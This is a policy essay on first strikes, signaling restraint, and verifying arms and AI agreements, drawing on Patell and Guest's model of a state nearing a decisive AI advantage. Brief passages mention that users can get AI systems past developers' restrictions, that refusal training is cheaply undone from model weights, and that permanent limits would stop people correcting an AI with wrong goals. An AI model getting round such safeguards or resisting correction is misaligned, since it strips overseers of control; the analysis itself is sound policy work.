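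A leader considering a first strike needs to know how often a feared attack actually comes. Only about one dispute in 30 became a major war, and the rival did not start all of those, so the leader's starting estimate should be no more than about 3%. The estimate should be higher in a serious crisis, but raising it enough to justify striking first requires strong evidence.

The experiments are more useful for judging what raises or lowers the danger of a first strike than for estimating its base rate. For example, they suggest that a narrow lead raises the danger, while expensive wars and valuable trade lower it.

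Evidence about prevention should not be used to estimate the danger of preemption. Someone who took Lindley's 29% as the share of wars that were preemptive would start with an estimate more than seven times too high. The 57% in *Preventive Wars* is even less relevant, because the players who chose war in that game knew that nobody could attack them. It is just as serious a mistake to use evidence about preemption to estimate the danger of prevention. Reiter's count of preemptive wars should not reassure a rising state whose neighbor is getting weaker every year.

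## Choosing a signal of restraint

A state that frightens its rival may want to show that it will leave the rival alone. Because an aggressive state can make the same promise, governments often back the promise with a signal that requires some sacrifice, but the sacrifice doesn't always help. Most of the theory of costly signals concerns states that want to look determined, and a state that wants to look peaceful faces a different problem.

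### Four ways a signal can be costly

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways to make a signal costly. Leaders can tie their hands, usually with a public pledge, so that they will suffer later if they break their word. They can also sink costs by spending something now that they can't recover, such as the money it takes to mobilize troops. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating commitment from signaling, which scholars had often confused. Tying hands changes what a state will want to do later, while sinking costs can only reveal what it already wants.

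Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, noticed that Fearon's two methods differ both in when the state incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct changes that cost. Combining these differences in other ways gives two more methods. A state incurs installment costs later, whatever it does. It incurs reducible costs now but can recover them by keeping its word.

| Kind of cost | When it falls | Does later conduct change it? | To show resolve | To show restraint |
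|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now | No | Building a base in an ally's country | Paying compensation for a past attack |
| Installment | Later | No | Running the base every year | Paying the compensation over 20 years |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the state pays only if it breaks its word | Vowing in public to defend the ally | Vowing in public not to attack |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the state recovers the cost by keeping its word | Building bomb shelters, which are useful only in a war | Leaving a deposit that the state gets back if it doesn't attack |

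Most real signals combine several of these. When the United States builds a nuclear base abroad, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an installment cost, which Quek puts at about $260 million a year for one NATO base. The state might stop paying installments, so a promise to pay them may need something else to tie its hands.

### Why restraint is harder to show than resolve

A costly signal can show resolve because a determined state has more to gain from being believed than a bluffer does. Suppose B will give up a disputed valley if it thinks A would fight for it. The valley is worth 8 to a determined A and 3 to a bluffing one. If A spends 5 on military exercises, B can conclude that A is determined, because a bluffer would not spend 5 to gain something worth 3.

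An aggressive state often has more to gain from signaling restraint than a peaceful one does. Either state is safe from attack if B trusts it, but the aggressive state can also attack B later, at a time of its choosing.

Reducible costs can also create what Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Bomb shelters make war less harmful to the state that builds them, which supports its threat to fight but undermines its promise not to. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy evacuated the families of American personnel from the base at Guantanamo. Soviet intelligence also reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, shortly before Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev decided to propose a peaceful settlement. Quek counts both steps as reducible costs that supported Kennedy's threat. A state that wants to reassure its rival should consider such steps carefully,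 even though they could not hurt anyone.

A state doesn't always need to signal restraint. *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining* concludes that threats are widely useful because they can win a state a better deal, while assurances are necessary only when war would result without them. If B already feels safe, A has little reason to make sacrifices to show its good intentions.

### Gestures that only a peaceful state would risk

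*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) shows that two trustworthy states can reassure each other through costly gestures if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Suppose A can withdraw its tanks from the border. It thinks there is a 70% chance that B will withdraw too and a 30% chance that B will seize the ground the tanks protected. Compared with the present standoff, losing that ground would leave A worse off by 5. Mutual withdrawal is worth 4 to a restrained A but only 2 to an aggressive A, because an aggressive A wants B's land and would have moved the tanks it needs to take it. Withdrawing is therefore worth (0.7 × 4) − (0.3 × 5) = 1.3 to a restrained A and (0.7 × 2) − (0.3 × 5) = −0.1 to an aggressive one. Only a restrained A would withdraw, so if A withdraws, B can conclude that it is restrained.

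In this example, the gesture separates the two types only if A puts between about 4.7 and 9.3 at risk. If the exposed ground were worth only 2, both types would withdraw, and if it were worth 10, neither would. In either case, B would learn nothing.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. However, a model can be right about the direction of a signal's effect and still be wrong about how often people end up cooperating. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* applies the theory to Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's efforts to reassure other countries at the end of the Cold War.

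What A gives up matters as much as how much it gives up. Withdrawing the tanks works because an aggressive A would lose more by it than a restrained A would. Suppose A instead exposes some farmland and keeps every weapon it would need for an invasion. Gaining B's trust might then be worth 6 to an aggressive A, and it would accept any risk up to 14. It would therefore copy any gesture a restrained A would make.

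### A state that is about to dominate its rival

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, study an extreme version of this problem, in which A is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage and B has one last chance to stop it by force. Their case is the United States developing powerful AI well before its rivals, although they think it is far from clear that AI could give any state such an advantage.

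In the model, A knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but B doesn't. A chooses a signal, and B then attacks or waits. If B waits, A gains its advantage and decides whether to dominate B. Suppose each side loses 10 if B attacks. If A dominates B, B loses 100, while A gains 50 if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. If B waits and A holds back, both get 0.

B can't tell from a sunk cost which type of A it faces. A restrained A saves 10 if B leaves it alone, so it will spend up to 10 to secure that. An aggressive A saves the same 10 and then gains 50, so it will spend up to 60. An aggressive A will therefore spend any amount that a restrained A would. A larger payment would make things worse, because if B accepted 30 as proof of restraint, only an aggressive A would spend it.

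Installment costs don't show whether A is restrained either, because A owes them whether or not it dominates B. An aggressive A will agree to them to get the chance to dominate B, and could probably stop meeting them once it has.

Tying hands can work only if the penalty for dominating B is at least as large as the gain. If the penalty is 30, an aggressive A will make the pledge, break it and still be 20 better off. If the penalty is 50 or more, an aggressive A gains nothing by breaking the pledge, so it makes the pledge and keeps it. A restrained A makes the same pledge, because it never expects to incur the penalty and B would treat silence as a sign of aggression. B can then safely wait because the penalty has changed what an aggressive A will do, although B has learned nothing about A's intentions.

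A reducible cost works under the same condition. If A has to give up something worth 50 or more, and recovers it only by showing restraint, even an aggressive A has no reason to dominate B. Patell and Guest think this is more promising than a public pledge because it doesn't depend on voters or foreign governments to punish A. They discuss putting assets in escrow as one way to do this.

A pledge does separate the two types in one special case. Suppose an aggressive A also fears that B might catch up if A leaves its advantage unused, and counts this danger as a loss of 15. The penalty for dominating B is 70. If an aggressive A makes the pledge, it gets −20 by breaking it and −15 by keeping it. If it refuses, B attacks and A gets −10. An aggressive A therefore refuses, while a restrained A makes the pledge and gets 0.

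This requires an aggressive state to dislike holding back at least as much as being attacked. The penalty must also exceed its gain from domination by at least the cost of the attack. Few states are likely to prefer a war today to the risk that a rival will catch up. Patell and Guest grant that a restrained state would presumably worry about this risk too, and if it worried as much as the aggressive one, it would also refuse the pledge.

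### When power and intentions change

One obstacle to all these signals is that A will be much more powerful by the time it has to keep its promise. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. The penalty has to outweigh what A could gain at that point by dominating B, and a penalty that looks large today may be too small. For example, if AI made A's economy ten times larger, a fine equal to 5% of today's economy would equal only 0.5% of the larger one.

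A's reputation may also lose value, because a state that can get its way everywhere may not need anyone's trust. Patell and Guest think A would still face some penalty for breaking a pledge, since it might rather lead a prosperous world than rule a hostile one. But they doubt that penalty would be enough to make a pledge credible by itself.

The other obstacle, which they call the type shift problem, is that A's intentions may change. New leaders take office, and leaders who were content with modest aims may want more when more becomes possible. After defeating Austria and France, the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck cultivated a reputation for restraint, which helped to delay an alliance between France and Russia. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* points out that his successors undermined that reputation.

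Suppose B is sure that A is restrained today, but thinks A might become aggressive before it gains its advantage. Patell and Guest show that B will attack if it thinks the chance of this is greater than its loss from attacking divided by its loss from being dominated, here 10/100, or 10%. If three elections were due before A gained its advantage, and each had a 4% chance of bringing an aggressive government to power, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 11.5%. B would then attack even though it knows A is peaceful today.

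Patell and Guest apply this calculation to a pledge that ties A's hands, but the calculation holds there only if the new government would gain more from domination than it would lose from the penalty. A penalty of 50 restrains every government that values domination at 50 or less, including future ones. Changing intentions are therefore a bigger problem for gestures that reveal what today's leaders want than for penalties that will bind their successors.

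### When the rival isn't certain

So far B has been certain that A will gain its advantage. A real rival might doubt that the technology can give anyone such an advantage, that A will get it first, or that A would use it for domination. Patell and Guest argue that these doubts make restraint much easier to show.

With the same costs as before, B attacks only when it puts the chance of domination above 10%. Suppose B thinks there is a 30% chance that A will gain a decisive advantage, and a 50% chance that A would then use it to dominate B. The chance of domination is 15%, so B attacks. If A can halve B's 50% estimate, the chance of domination falls to 7.5% and B waits, even though it still thinks there is a 25% chance that A would use a decisive advantage to dominate it.

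| What B comes to believe | Chance that A gains the advantage | Chance that A would use it | Chance of domination | B's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its original view | 30% | 50% | 15% | Attack |
| A is less likely to be aggressive | 30% | 25% | 7.5% | Wait |
| The technology is less likely to be decisive | 15% | 50% | 7.5% | Wait |
| A is somewhat more restrained, but closer to success | 45% | 35% | 16% | Attack |

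A can lower B's estimate of the chance that A would use its advantage, even if an aggressive state would copy every signal, because a penalty can help without being large enough to stop every aggressive government. Suppose B thinks an aggressive government is equally likely to value domination at 20 or at 80. Both types would sign a pledge with a penalty of 30, but only the type that values domination at 80 would break it. The pledge lowers B's estimate from 50% to 25%, although B still can't tell which type of government A has.

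A can also provide evidence that an aggressive state would find hard to copy consistently. A signal that both types always send leaves B's estimate of the chance that A is aggressive at 50%. To lower that estimate to 25%, B has to see evidence that is three times as likely to come from a restrained state as from an aggressive one. No single speech will do this, but a long record might, because an aggressive government would have to keep up the pretense in its budgets, appointments and hundreds of meetings.

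Patell and Guest suggest several ways to build such a record. The United States could keep up regular diplomacy, which would also give rivals fresh evidence if its intentions changed. It could appoint officials who have shown restraint throughout their careers. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave. Users can often get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, so such a specification would be evidence of good intentions rather than a guarantee.

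Congress could also take more control over decisions to strike first, so that a president who ordered a strike alone would face greater consequences. The law would need to be worded to cover strikes that rely on AI. A bill introduced in 2014 defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. A first strike that relied on AI might involve no soldiers and end sooner.

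Businesses can also make a leader's words more informative. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* studies companies that make expensive changes because they expect two countries to cooperate. If the changes are expensive enough, a leader who intends to cooperate can reveal this by saying so. Presumably a leader who planned to cheat would not want the country's own companies to waste so much money.

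An attempt at reassurance can also backfire. Patell and Guest note that new rules for secret weapons programs that use AI might suggest that such weapons are coming. In the example in the last row of the table, B becomes less worried about A's intentions, but its estimate of A's progress rises by more, so the announcement leaves B slightly more afraid. Before making a promise about a weapon, a government should therefore consider what the promise would reveal about its progress.

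A can also try to raise the level of risk that B will accept. Suppose B expects to gain 5 from A's technology if A holds back, perhaps because it produces new medicines. B's limit then rises from 10% to about 14%. B's doubts about whether an attack would work have a larger effect. In the model, an attack is sure to stop A. If it had only a 50% chance of doing so, B would attack only when it put the chance of domination above 20%, so the original 15% would not lead to war.

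The promise may not have to last forever either. If B expects to catch up with A in ten years, B only needs to believe that A will hold back until then.

### Whether people believe promises of restraint

Experiments can show whether people respond to these signals as the theory expects, though most ask members of the public to judge imaginary governments. In Quek's experiments, 1,707 American adults read that Country X had threatened to go to war over territory. Each person learned about one kind of cost, set at 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 was extremely costly. They then rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

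| Kind of cost | Rating at a cost of 0 | At a cost of 2 | At a cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

Among low costs, only reducible ones made the threat more believable than no cost at all, perhaps because a half-hearted signal of any other kind suggests a lack of resolve. Installment costs had the weakest effect, and the difference between a cost of 0 and a cost of 10 could easily be due to chance.

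These results need some caution, because three of the four kinds of cost changed people's answers less than the wording alone did. At a cost of 0 the four signals are the same in substance, yet their ratings range from 3.11 to 4.45. And because the participants were judging threats, the experiments don't show which costs would make a promise of restraint believable.

The experiment in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* tested such a promise. In it, 1,028 Americans advised their government in an imaginary crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognize its claim to islands administered by Japan. China threatened to put pressure on American forces if the United States refused, and promised peaceful relations if it agreed. Some participants read that China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam over other islands, and the rest read that it had made further demands on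 Vietnam after the deal.

China's record of keeping its deal raised participants' belief in its promise by about a third of a point on a five-point scale and made them about 13% less willing to resist. It had no clear effect on how seriously they took the threat, so China could look restrained without looking less resolved. When participants read that China was the stronger side in the region, their belief in its threat rose by about 0.4 points, but their belief in its promise fell by about 0.2. This supports the view that stronger states find it harder to reassure others, although the effect was small.

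In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) points out that in the scenario where China pressed Vietnam for more, China both broke its word and behaved more aggressively, and either could have made participants distrust it. Takei therefore kept the behavior the same. 1,515 American adults read that China or Japan had announced a massive military buildup, and about half also read that this departed from the country's earlier commitment to peace.

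Learning about the broken commitment cut the share of respondents who would believe China's future commitments by 18 percentage points. For Japan, an American ally, the share fell by 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Takei also asked about trust, support for the new policy and willingness to work with the country's government. Only three of the eight comparisons on these questions showed a significant loss, and China did no worse than Japan.

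If people generally forgive their allies this easily, a state that breaks a promise to a rival will lose credibility mainly with countries that already distrusted it. The countries whose help it needs most may hardly punish it.

It is also unclear whether a leader's own voters would punish a broken promise of restraint. Political scientists use the term audience costs for the political damage leaders suffer when they break their word in public. As Takei reports, Levy and colleagues found in 2015 that Americans disapproved of a president who promised to stay out of a conflict and then joined it. Quek found a similar effect in 2017. But Takei and Paolino did not find the effect when they repeated Levy and colleagues' experiment in a study published in 2023. They suggest that it may depend on the time and the context.

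History gives little support to audience costs either, at least for threats. Quek notes that Trachtenberg examined a dozen great-power crises and found "little evidence" that audience costs played a crucial role in any of them. Patell and Guest add that voters may not want to punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if their own country benefits.

Takei's experiment shows that a broken promise makes later promises less believable, but he acknowledges that it doesn't show whether the risk of losing credibility makes the first promise more believable. That effect should depend on how much the state will need others to believe it later. A government that will soon have to negotiate over trade, loans and military bases has a good reason to protect its reputation. Someone judging a pledge can therefore ask what its maker would still need from other countries after breaking it.

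## Making a promise safe to believe

A state can rely on a promise from a rival it doesn't trust if the rival would gain nothing by breaking the promise or can no longer break it. This matters most when an aggressive state would copy any costly signal a restrained one might send. The two sides can then change what each can do instead of guessing at each other's intentions. Some of these changes need no trust because a state can make them alone, but others work only if the rival trusts a custodian, a sensor or an inspector.

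### Forces that survive a first strike

The ability to strike back after an attack requires the least trust. A state can hide missiles at sea or bury its command posts without anyone's permission, and these measures protect it whatever its rival intends. They also make the state less dangerous to its rival, because the state no longer has to attack first to save its forces.

As the preemption test showed, no division of the prize will keep the peace if A has a 0.65 chance of winning when it strikes first and a 0.35 chance when B strikes first. The table shows three ways to change this.

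| | A's chance if it strikes first | A's chance if B strikes first | Cost of war to each side | Shares for A that keep the peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.1 | None |
| Only B protects its forces | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.1 | 0.45 only |
| Both protect their forces | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| Neither does, but both can still retaliate heavily | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.3 | 0.35 to 0.65 |

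If only B protects its forces, one peaceful split becomes possible, and it favors B, so A has a good reason to protect its own forces too. In the last row, surprise still helps as much as before, but each side keeps enough weapons to do great damage even if it loses.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller notes that a state protecting AI development from attack pays for most defenses up front, and that partial protection may achieve little because the attacker can target the remaining weak points. He finds resilience measures, such as backup sites, attractive because they threaten nobody, although they may make the companies that adopt them less efficient.

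Disarmament can also undo this protection. Schelling imagined a state that needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker. Each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one of the state's own.

| Missiles the victim has | Missiles the attacker must fire to leave fewer than 100 | What the victim has left if both sides start equal and the attacker fires everything |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | More than 200 | About 100 |
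| 400 | More than 800 | About 200 |
| 800 | More than 2,400 | About 400 |

A treaty that cut both sides from 800 missiles to 200 would therefore bring each closer to a successful first strike. It would also make cheating more tempting, because an attacker would have to hide only a few missiles to push the victim below 100, compared with more than 1,600 under a limit of 800.

This arithmetic assumes that each missile can destroy only one other. If each carried three warheads, 800 missiles could deliver 2,400 warheads, and equality at 800 would be no safer than equality at 200 was with single warheads. Submarines that the attacker can't find would be safe even in small numbers. Anyone negotiating a limit should therefore consider how many weapons would survive an attack, as well as how many each side may own.

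### Steps too small to betray

Forces that would survive a first strike do less to reassure a state that fears decline. Suppose A's chance of winning is about to fall from 0.6 to 0.5, and B will later concede only the least A would accept instead of fighting. The cost of war would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.5 before A would wait, because a costlier war also weakens A's position in every later negotiation.

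B can avoid war by growing more slowly. If A's chance of winning falls all at once next year, waiting is worth at most 4.6 to A and war is worth 5, so A fights. If B spreads the same growth over two years, it becomes just as strong one year later, but A's chance of winning next year is still 0.55, so B has to concede enough then to keep A from fighting. Waiting is now worth up to 5.05 to A, so A waits.

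Slowing down doesn't always work. Krainin found that even a gradual decline can lead a patient state to fight if the decline lasts long enough. A must also be able to see that B is keeping to the slower pace.

Two states can disarm in stages on the same principle. Suppose each has missiles that threaten the other. Each state loses 4 by removing its own missiles and gains 12 if its rival removes theirs, so each would have a net gain of 8 if both disarmed. If both are supposed to remove all their missiles on the same day, each does better by keeping its own, whatever the other does.

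Now suppose they do it in eight equal stages and stop if either holds back. In each stage, each state gives up something worth 0.5 and gains something worth 1.5. A state that cheats in the first stage saves 0.5 but loses a net gain of 1 in each of the seven remaining stages. Each state risks only what it gives up in one stage, so it doesn't have to trust the other very far.

The promise is weakest at the last stage, when a side that cheats saves 0.5 and has nothing left to lose. If both sides expect cheating then, they have no reason to be honest in the stage before, and by the same reasoning, cooperation can fail at every earlier stage. Something valuable therefore has to continue after the last missile is gone, such as trade worth more than 0.5 that stops if either side cheats. Mueller similarly concludes that rewards tend to work best when the benefits are "ongoing but conditional on good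 behavior".

Some things don't divide into stages. A ridge that commands a border changes the odds all at once, and so might a technological breakthrough.

### Something to lose

If the sides can't make each step small, they can penalize betrayal. The gunslinger version of the dispute between A and B shows how large the penalty has to be. Peace is worth 0.5 to each side, and being attacked while waiting is worth 0.25. Suppose each side leaves a deposit with a custodian, who destroys it if that side strikes first.

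| Size of deposit | Attacking a rival that waits is worth | Both attacking is worth | Waiting is best if the rival's chance of attacking is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.55 | 0.40 | Never best |
| 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.34 | 10% |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 50% |
| 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.24 | Always best |

A deposit slightly above 0.05 removes the gain from attacking a trusting rival, but a frightened side will still attack. The deposit must exceed 0.15 to remove fear as a motive too.

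Patell and Guest explore deposits, or escrow, as a way for the United States to back a promise of restraint. Deciding when to return the deposit is hard, since the United States could wait to get it back and then attack. One answer is to deposit something that its owner can use without ever taking it back. For example, the United States could keep many AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips.

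Because AI could make the owner much richer, Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one that AI can't make more abundant, such as prized historical artifacts. An aggressive state might also take its deposit back by force, but it would have to overpower the custodian and the rival at the same time. Otherwise, the custodian could destroy the deposit as soon as the attack began.

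An outside power can play a similar role by promising to punish whichever side strikes first. But that promise is also a commitment, which the guarantor must be able and willing to keep. Under the Treaty of Locarno, Britain guaranteed France's security against a German attack. Coe and Vaynman (2019) report in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that in 1933 British ministers worried that inspections of British forces would show France that this guarantee was "of no use at all".

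### What happened to Iran's automatic penalty

Governments can make a penalty more believable by removing the need to agree on it after a violation. The 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear program did this with a "snapback". Any participant could notify the United Nations Security Council that another was seriously failing to meet its commitments. United Nations sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally veto new sanctions, but vetoing this resolution would let the old ones return.

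Britain, France and Germany used the snapback on August 28, 2025. The Security Council didn't pass a resolution to continue sanctions relief, so the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China objected. The snapback worked as its designers intended. But Iran, Russia and China called the move legally void, and no procedure could make an unwilling country enforce the sanctions.

The threat of the snapback hadn't kept Iran within the deal's limits either. The United States had left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then had much less to lose by exceeding the limits, which it began to do in 2019. The deal contained a quick penalty for Iran but nothing comparable for an American withdrawal. An automatic penalty, like any threat, deters only if the side that complies gets what it was promised.

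Patell and Guest go further and consider letting machines impose the penalty. For example, a switch could cut the power to a country's main military data centers if sensors detected that it had launched a first strike. They doubt whether anyone should be able to override such a system. An override might let a dominant state escape the penalty, but without one, a false alarm could be a disaster, and a rival might trigger a false alarm deliberately.

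Even rare false alarms are harmful when the penalty is large. Suppose the penalty is 50, enough to deter an aggressive state that values domination at 50, and there is a 1% chance of a false alarm each year. Over ten years, a state that never attacks has nearly a 10% chance of being penalized at least once, an expected loss of almost 5. It would lose only 10 if it were attacked. A restrained state could reasonably refuse such a system, but refusing would make it look aggressive.

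### Making the forbidden act impossible

A state could instead give up the ability to do what its rival fears. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. If it works, the rival needn't know anything about the state's intentions or estimate how much a penalty would hurt. But the rival has to be sure the ability is gone, so this option requires the most confidence in technology and inspection.

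In 1987, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed one version, the active shield, which is a weapon with built-in constraints that limit or prevent its use for attack. For example, it might fire only after detecting an attack on its owner. The locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons offer some precedent, although they restrain individual officers and not the government they serve.

The shield has to detect an attack correctly even though both sides have reasons to deceive it. Its owner could fake an attack to unlock it, and an enemy could disguise a real attack to keep it locked. Each side will also argue for conditions that it secretly knows how to fool. A simpler rule is easier to protect. For example, a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory only has to detect its own location, without determining who started the war.

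A state with some active shields and a large ordinary arsenal can still attack with the ordinary weapons or build new weapons without the constraints, so its rival needs to inspect much more than the shields. Patell and Guest think even an incomplete guarantee might help if it made a first strike likely to fail while leaving defense likely to succeed.

A state could try to build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them. It could limit the chips with proposed devices that would allow only certain kinds of computation, though these may take several years to develop. It could also train the models to refuse, but anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, can undo such training cheaply. And an AI system that only does harmless research might still invent something its owner could use as a weapon.

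AI systems also help build their successors. A system that reliably refuses to plan an attack provides little reassurance if it will help design another that would plan one. Patell and Guest suggest that each system could refuse to build a successor unless the successor had the same limits. Nobody knows how to make that work over many generations, and succeeding would also be dangerous. People may need to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a technique that makes its behavior permanent would stop them. The technique could just as easily make a bad rule permanent.

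### When inspection helps the inspector attack

All these remedies, except forces that a state protects alone, depend on somebody noticing a breach. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often can't allow inspections thorough enough to catch cheating, because such inspections may also show the inspecting side how to attack.

In their model, one state might arm and the other might respond with war or weapons of its own. Under an agreement between them, the chance of catching a cheat must be high enough to make cheating unattractive, and what the inspectors learn must not make it worthwhile for their government to attack.

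The earlier example of a secret weapon shows how the two requirements can conflict. B will build the weapon if it thinks the chance of discovery is below about 57%. Suppose A's satellites and spies would detect the weapon 27% of the time, so inspections have to add 30 percentage points to deter B. A holds 0.6 of the prize and has a 0.6 chance of winning a war. A will keep the peace unless the inspections raise its chance of winning above 0.7.

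If each ten points of detection also adds two points to A's chance of winning, A's chance rises to 0.66 and the agreement holds. If each ten points adds four points, A's chance rises to 0.72, and A would do better to attack. B foresees this, so it refuses the inspectors. Both sides then prefer an agreement to an arms race, but no level of inspection is acceptable to both.

Coe and Vaynman find that an agreement would always be possible if inspections revealed nothing except cheating, however tempting it was to cheat. How serious a problem it is that inspectors see other things too depends on what they have to look for and where. Reactors and enrichment plants are large and few, so a ban on producing nuclear material is fairly easy to check. Turning the material into a bomb takes less space and can look like ordinary explosives testing, so inspectors would have to visit many military bases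 to rule it out.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships without inspections, because the ships were easy to count and took years to build. The powers didn't agree to limit armies and aircraft, which would have required inspectors. British officials feared that inspectors would discover how low Britain's stocks of war material were.

The United States and the Soviet Union avoided the problem in the 1987 treaty that banned their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Washington first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized it couldn't accept them itself. The final treaty allowed continuous checks at only one production plant on each side. At the Soviet plant, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

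Coe and Vaynman's account of Iraq is more debatable. Iraq had ended its weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, most often at the palaces of its ruler, Saddam Hussein, and at the office that protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams, so he had good reason to fear what inspectors would learn. American officials took his resistance as evidence of hidden weapons. The account explains Iraq's behavior well, but Coe and Vaynman also conclude that the United States would not have invaded in 2003 if inspections had posed no danger to Saddam. That is harder to accept, because the United States wanted him gone and might not have left him in power even with proof that he had disarmed.

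They suggest three things that ease the conflict between the two requirements. A trusted outsider can inspect a state and report only whether it is complying, although a rival can infiltrate such a body, as happened in Iraq. Better satellites and sensors can replace some inspections. Open societies also have fewer secrets for an inspector to discover by accident.

Checks can be imperfect, but governments have to agree on how much doubt to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that both numbers were political judgments, not technical ones. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive inspections.

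### Why AI may be in a "dead zone"

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) extends this argument to technologies with both civilian and military uses. An agreement is hardest to reach when the two uses look alike and the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors then have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and they see other secrets wherever they look. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination the "dead zone" for arms control.

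In their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place AI in this zone. The same program might manage deliveries for a shop or supplies for an army. They expect effective checks to require access to algorithms, training data and plans for using the system, which few states would give a rival. Nuclear power was easier to inspect because it had its own buildings, and a visit to a reactor revealed little about a country's tanks or aircraft.

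They propose that the leading states and companies form a cartel to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. Its members could require military systems to carry a digital mark, run on separate hardware or explain their decisions in a form that people can check. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow the same rules to buy military AI from its members. Similarly, during the Cold War, long-range missiles and space rockets looked much alike on the ground until governments put the missiles in underground silos to protect them.

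Companies might join for commercial reasons. Members could sell to governments that buy only approved systems, and governments would pay for some of the enforcement. American chemical companies had a similar reason to support the treaty banning chemical weapons, because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

Under the cartel, owners choose which military systems to mark, so an unmarked system could be civilian or secretly military. The cartel would still need audits, which bring back the original problem. Vaynman and Volpe also say that it can work only if nobody could use a secret lead to eliminate rivals, so it doesn't help with a decisive strategic advantage. It looks more useful for preventing mistakes between states that already want to restrain their competition.

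### Checking AI without copying it

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful about computer-based checks in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They assume that AI will improve quickly, that developers can spread training across many small data centers, and that rules will have to cover secret government uses. Even so, they think that states, which can't yet verify compliance with rules on computing in data centers, could do so after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying detailed rules for AI in weapons.

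One of their schemes addresses the fear of exposing secrets. States would install simple monitoring hardware in their data centers and build a separate one that both sides had checked. Sensitive records could go there for analysis, and only the answer would come out.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another approach, in which an inspector's equipment records a hash (a short code computed from the data) of everything that enters or leaves a data center. The inspector can later ask the owner to show that the declared work matches these hashes. If it does, the inspector can be satisfied that the data center did no undeclared work.

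*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. Three are technical: security features in the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, national intelligence agencies, and interviews with staff. The human layers need little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers solve many remaining problems.

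The value of several layers depends on how independent they are. If each of the six independently had a 30% chance of catching a violation, together they would have about an 88% chance. But a state that had bribed or frightened its staff into silence might defeat all three human layers at once, which would reduce the chance to about 66%.

Vaynman and Volpe's strongest objection thus applies to weapons, where Harack and colleagues largely agree with them. Whether it also applies to large data centers depends on whether engineers can build devices that both sides trust. Daley warns that better AI analysis could help inspectors detect violations but also infer secrets from whatever they were allowed to see.

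### Showing that something does not exist

These technical checks work only at sites the inspector knows about. A state that wants to reassure its rival also has to show that it has no hidden data centers. An inspector can prove a violation by finding one, but an honest state has nothing it can show to prove that there are none.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that finding hidden computers is the part of an AI agreement that fails first as AI needs less computing power. Inspectors can watch the chips in a monitored building even if a violation requires only a few of them. They can also track new chips from the factory, because only a handful of companies can make the most advanced ones. Existing chips that nobody declared are much harder to find.

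The research group Epoch AI has identified the sites of about 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It was looking only for large data centers, so a full search would find more. It has also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them, but hundreds of thousands or even millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 powerful chips, but may miss smaller ones.

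People involved in running a hidden data center could also reveal it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) recommends interviews and whistleblower protection, because running a data center involves researchers, hardware sellers, cooling technicians and many others. But a small site employs fewer people who might talk.

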